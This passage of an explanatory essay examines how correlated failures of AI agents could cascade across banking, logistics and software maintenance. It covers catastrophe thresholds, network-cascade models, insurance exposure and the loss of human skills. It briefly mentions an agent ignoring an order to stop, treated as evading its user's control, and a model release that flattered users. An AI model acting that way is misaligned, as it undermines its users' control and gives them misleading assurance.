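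Banks would first need to know when they are dealing with an agent. Barr said in the speech that banks cannot always verify an agent's identity or whether the customer gave it permission, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks much like the customer.

A confirmation step also slows a bank run, because each transfer has to wait for a customer to approve it. But it protects less if customers approve every request without reading it, or give the agent permission in advance to move money at its own discretion. Breeden expects that involving a person in every action will not be realistic, and lists consent to a series of transactions among the questions that regulators have to settle. Standing permission could be limited, for example to a maximum amount per day.

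Consent checks would do little against a run in which customers really want their money. Everyone who withdrew from Silicon Valley Bank had agreed to the transfer. To survive such a run, a bank needs enough cash, or enough bonds already held at the central bank that it can borrow against within minutes. It could also delay large withdrawals, as an exchange halts trading. But while a shareholder can usually wait 15 minutes to sell, a company that can't reach its deposits may be unable to pay its staff, and news of the delay could frighten customers of other banks.

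## Whether correlated agent failures could become a catastrophe

A company that can't access its deposits for a few days has a serious problem, but few people would call it a catastrophe. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as one. A California law uses 50 deaths or injuries, while some researchers who study global catastrophes use ten million deaths.

### From 50 people to a tenth of humanity

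California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to assess "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

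The law also counts harm only if it results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An honest mistake, such as an agent accidentally paying an invoice twice, fits none of these. But an agent that ignores an order to stop might count as evading its user's control, in which case the law would cover some accidents. The legislature's findings mention malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk, but the definition leaves out ordinary ones. The definition also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

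Research on global catastrophes uses far higher thresholds. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) suggest that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would be too little to count as a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would be enough. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* sets the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

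| Source | Deaths | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion |
| Global Challenges Foundation | About 820 million today | None given |

The estimated 167 extra deaths from the Iberian blackout exceed California's threshold. The estimated $5.4 billion in losses from the CrowdStrike outage also exceed it if lost business counts as lost property, but the law says only that property can be "tangible or intangible". Reaching the lower of the two global thresholds would take about 60,000 such blackouts or 1,900 such outages.

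### One faulty update in three industries

Suppose a provider updates its main model overnight. When another system is slow to confirm a request, agents running the new version treat the request as failed and send it again, instead of checking first as the old version did.

Anthropic's misrouted requests and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o are precedents for a release like this. The defect could pass the provider's tests if the test systems always responded promptly. A staged release would catch it only if somebody noticed the duplicates in the first group of customers, and a duplicate payment may go unnoticed until an accountant compares the books with the bank statement. Customers that had set their agents to stay on an older version of the model would be safe.

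The damage could start with payments. Suppose 20,000 firms let agents pay 200 invoices a day each, and the agents repeat the 2% of payments that banks are slow to confirm. They would pay 80,000 invoices twice, and at $5,000 each, that is $400 million sent by mistake. Santander's British bank had a smaller accident like this on Christmas Day 2021, when a scheduling fault made it repeat about 75,000 payments worth £130 million. Agents could only do this through many banks at once if each repeat looked like a new payment. Many payment systems prevent that with an idempotency key, a reference that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the bank can discard the copy. This safeguard fails if the agent writes a new request with a new key. Even then, most recipients would have to return the money. If firms recovered 95% of it, they would lose $20 million.

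Repeated requests also add to the load on the banks' systems. If a share f of requests times out and agents repeat each one until they get an answer, the total number of requests grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The total rises by about 2% when f is 2% and doubles when f is 50%. More requests slow the systems down, which raises f again. Banks can break this loop by limiting how many requests they accept from each customer per minute.

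Ordering agents would meanwhile duplicate orders for goods. A partial precedent is the network-equipment maker Cisco, which wrote off about $2.2 billion of stock in 2001, partly because customers who faced long waits had placed the same order with several suppliers. Those duplicates took months to build up and agents could produce them in a day, but warehouse staff would still have hours before loading a lorry to notice that a shop had ordered the same pallet four times. The duplicates would cause serious shortages only if they displaced food or medicine for days without anyone cancelling them. A rule that holds repeated orders for an hour would stop most of them.

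The most dangerous errors would be in software maintenance. If a server takes four minutes to restart and the agent in charge restarts it again after every three, the server never comes back. Amazon's health checks caused a similar problem in October 2025 by repeatedly removing healthy equipment from service. An agent might also repeat a database change, such as a 5% price rise, and leave every price wrong. Such errors would spread widely only if many firms let agents change live systems without a second person's approval, and if the affected systems included some that banks and warehouses need. Capping the number of machines an agent can restart at once would limit the outage but wouldn't prevent the pricing errors.

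The provider would probably withdraw the update within hours of learning about the fault, and firms would then spend days clearing the backlog. A disruption of several weeks would require many firms to have lost both their data and the staff who could work without agents. Payments, logistics and software repair have never failed together for that long.

Several safeguards can keep a bad update from causing lasting harm, but this is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a bad update happens once in five years, and lasting harm requires four safeguards to fail, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, lasting harm happens about once in 50,000 years. If all four fail for a common reason in just 1% of cases, perhaps because agents running the updated model operate them, it happens about once in 500 years.

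### Lost service, lost data and lost lives

Lost service is the most likely harm and the easiest to repair. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so a $10 trillion loss equals about one month of global output. A disruption that cut global output by 5% would have to last about 20 months to cost that much. A disruption of a few days could cost many billions of dollars and still fall far short of $10 trillion.

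Losing data can do damage long after service returns. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted much of the computing system of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members, because someone had left a setting blank. The fund recovered its records from backups, some with another provider, but members could not use their accounts for about a week. Gradual corruption is harder to undo than deletion. If an agent enters wrong figures for 30 days and the firm keeps backups for only 14 days, every backup contains errors. The firm then has to reconstruct the right figures from invoices, bank statements and its partners' records, and those records may contain errors from the same model.

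Deaths would mostly come indirectly, from disruptions to hospitals, electricity, water and medicine. About 8,400 people die in the United States on an average day, so a disruption that raised mortality by 1% for one day would kill 84, more than California's threshold. Statisticians might never be able to separate those deaths from normal variation. Confirmed deaths from such disruptions are rarer. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

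About 62 million people die worldwide each year, so ten million additional deaths in a year would be a 16% increase. Duplicate payments and broken software could contribute to a toll that large only if they kept food, power or medicine from large populations for weeks or months, and nobody found another way to supply those people.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Mutual dependence between systems could turn a moderate failure into a complete one. Agents need cloud servers and networks to run, and firms increasingly use agents to maintain those servers and networks. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) analysed a simple version of this problem in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their model could represent a network of power stations and a network of the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and each works only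 if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

When some power stations fail, their computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from their network, so those computers and their power stations also fail. This continues until no more stations or computers fail.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for networks with random links. If each node (a station or a computer) has k links on average, a single network breaks into small disconnected pieces once the share of surviving nodes drops below 1/k. For two dependent networks, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it reaches the threshold, while a dependent pair can lose only 39%. The table shows the results of the equations for three initial losses.

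| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

More than a third of the dependent pair of networks still works after a loss of 38%, but none of it works after a loss of 40%. An operator who had seen the networks survive every earlier failure would have little warning of this collapse.

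The collapse takes time, however. After the 40% loss, the working share drops to 53%, 43% and 39% in the first three stages of the cascade. It then falls by less than three percentage points in each of the next nine stages, and reaches zero three stages later. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) points out that a small intervention during the slow phase could stop the cascade. But operators might mistake the slow phase for the end of the cascade and not intervene.

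Weaker dependence between networks removes the sudden drop. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models networks in which some nodes can work without a partner. In one case, every node in network B needs network A, but only some nodes in A need B. If fewer than about 21% of A's nodes need B, the working part of B shrinks gradually as the initial loss grows, although failures still pass back and forth. This is an argument for keeping some firms or departments able to work without agents, even if most cannot.

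The result depends on the networks' structure. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied lattices, in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours. Any dependence between lattices made their collapse abrupt. Two fully dependent lattices collapsed once 17% of the nodes in each had failed, while a single lattice collapsed at 41%. Roads and power lines resemble lattices more than random networks do, because long links are expensive.

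Models with more realistic physics can give the opposite result. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) linked a model of the Polish power grid to a communication network and knocked out 5% of the nodes. In two of the three versions they tested, more links made the grid safer because controllers could use them to reduce supply or demand before overloads spread. More links made the grid less safe only in the version where power equipment shut down as soon as its communication link failed. They consider that version unrealistic because engineers normally design grids to avoid such shutdowns.

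Valdez and colleagues stress that the simpler models show possible mechanisms and cannot predict how a particular system will behave. For agents, it is therefore useful to ask what a firm does when its agent stops. A link to an agent may help more than it hurts if employees can still pay suppliers by hand, but if payments stop with the agent, the firm has created the kind of link that Korkali and colleagues warn about.

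### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar worry by studying real accidents. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack or easy substitute, so operators can't pause to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can wait a week, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

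Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident from a combination of small failures, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disputed this. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have both properties but very few serious accidents, and credited constant training, backup staff and a willingness to let the person with the most expertise decide in an emergency. Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found enough near-accidents to side mostly with Perrow. In 1999, the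 sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's two properties are too loosely defined to measure and that the theory explains few real disasters. Perrow himself blamed bad management for many of the most famous ones, including Bhopal and Chernobyl.

Recent outages support both sides. Amazon's fits Perrow's account well, because two copies of a program did their normal work in an order nobody had planned for and left an address record empty. CrowdStrike's crash supports the other side, because any of several ordinary checks would have prevented it. In the invented accident, warehouse staff have a better chance than bank staff of stopping the duplicates, because payments are tightly coupled and deliveries are much less so. The Berkeley findings are less reassuring for firms that use agents than for navies. Carrier crews stay reliable because they practise the work every day, and staff lose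 that practice when their firm gives its daily work to agents.

### Repair, lost skills and growing dependence

Losing an agent is most harmful when something else is already broken. When Facebook's network failed for about six hours in October 2021, the outage also disabled the internal tools its engineers would normally have used to diagnose it, so they had to go to the data centres in person. Coding agents could create the same problem at many companies at once. If the update that causes a failure also reaches the agents engineers use to investigate it, the engineers lose their usual help or, worse, get confident wrong advice. Claude Code's first answer to Callum McMahon was that the LiteLLM malware was not malware, even though the model was working normally that day.

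People may also get worse at work they no longer do. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

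*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hands-on control was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. An accounts clerk who returns to manual work after two years might likewise remember how to make a payment but be slow to notice an error in the list of payments due.

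More reliable agents could increase losses if firms rely on them more. Suppose an agent fails once a year, and each failure costs only $1 million because trained staff step in. A new model fails once in ten years, so the firm lets the staff go, and a failure now costs $20 million. The average annual loss rises from $1 million to $2 million. The firm may still save money overall because it no longer pays the staff, but the firms and customers that depend on it bear part of the larger loss and get none of the savings.

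There is some evidence that people check agents less as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably stopped approving each step and instead watched for trouble. That works when one person follows one agent, but it would work less well for an employee following twenty.

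### Slow adoption and reversible errors

The main reply to these worries is that firms will not hand critical work to AI agents quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving fast but argue that the speed of their effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. Approval rules, professional standards and inertia delay the point at which a fault in one model could stop a large part of the economy, which gives firms time to learn from smaller accidents.

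The history of AI in high-stakes work supports this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that organisations in such fields still mostly use simple statistical models, decades after better ones were invented, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation. It gives the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. However, hospitals had adopted the tool before the problem was widely known, which counts against the argument.

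Which firms adopt AI first may matter more than how many do. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI in their operations, but according to Ramp's figures, technology companies and engineering teams account for much of the spending. Other firms depend on the software those teams maintain. A bank with no agents of its own can still lose service because an agent fails at its cloud provider or payroll supplier. Slow adoption therefore offers the least protection in software maintenance, where failures would do the most to delay recovery in the hypothetical accident.

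Most wrong actions can also be stopped or undone. In the same study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, and that about 73% came from agents with some human involvement. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could not see everything that happened outside the conversation. At a rate of 0.8%, a fleet that takes 100 million actions a day would still take 800,000 irreversible ones, though many would be as harmless as sending an email.

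Spreading an error over many firms can also spread the work of repairing it. The 80,000 duplicate payments come to four per firm. If an employee needs 15 minutes to recover each one, every firm loses an hour, whereas a single bank that had to trace all 80,000 would need 20,000 hours. But spreading the error helps less when every firm needs the same outside help. Twenty thousand firms with damaged databases would all call the same few specialists, and many would wait for weeks.

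Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why: everyone benefits from a robust system, but only a few pay for it. A bank that keeps staff to process payments by hand protects its customers' suppliers as well as itself, but the suppliers do not help pay those staff. Mengesha argues that AI safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how to respond to them. The paper proposes shared protocols, commitments made in advance and permanent forums for coordination, modelled on nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

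The optimistic view thus depends partly on work that few people have an incentive to do. In a survey by the insurer AXA, only 9% of the experts who named AI as a top risk thought the authorities were well prepared (Rosanes, 2026, *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*).

### What insurers will cover

Correlated failures could bankrupt an insurer. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and half of each firm's 1% annual risk comes from a shared fault, as in the earlier example. The insurer pays about $5 million in most years and $1 billion once in 200 years. Its average payout is $10 million a year, but premiums that comfortably cover that average would still leave it bankrupt in the bad year.

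Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that produced thousands of claims at once.

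Cyber insurers have changed their policies less. Reuters found in August 2026 that companies such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI (reported in Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Much of the exposure is also hard to see. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that AI losses turn up under cyber, directors' and liability policies, so confirmed AI claims understate the total. One faulty update could therefore produce claims in several departments of the same insurer, each of which had assumed its risks were independent of the others'.

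Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem in November 2026. It distinguishes concentration, where many firms rely on one supplier, from correlation, where systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways because they share data or design. It also sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses with clear causes, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover, to systemic losses whose causes and size nobody can work out in advance. The duplicate payments would fall between these, in the zone for identifiable faults that hit many companies at once.

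The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. It is better evidence of what worries insurers than of how large the risk is. The warning signs it suggests are more useful because outsiders can check them. They are rising premiums, lower limits on cover, new exclusions and tougher demands for documentation. Some insurers have added exclusions, but these show only that those insurers do not want to carry the risk. They may expect heavy losses, or they may lack the data to set a price.

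The insurance market Lloyd's of London has estimated what shared failures could cost. *Cloud Down* (2018), which it produced with the modelling company AIR, considers an incident that takes one of the three largest cloud providers offline in the United States for three to six days. The central estimates of the loss range from $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay about a fifth. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

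Only the most extreme of the three versions exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold, and it assumes a deliberate attack. To reach the same loss, an accident would have to cause equally lasting disruption without anyone trying to prolong it. There has been no real event of that size to check the model against, so the wide range of its estimates is more informative than the average.

No insurer could cover losses of that size. Cueto reports that the Zurich study suggests governments and insurers share the largest losses through schemes like those some countries have for terrorism and natural disasters. Such a scheme would spread the cost over taxpayers without reducing the damage. It could also reduce the damage if it covered only firms that regularly test whether they can work without their agents. This condition would also reward those firms for some of the resilience that benefits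 everyone else.
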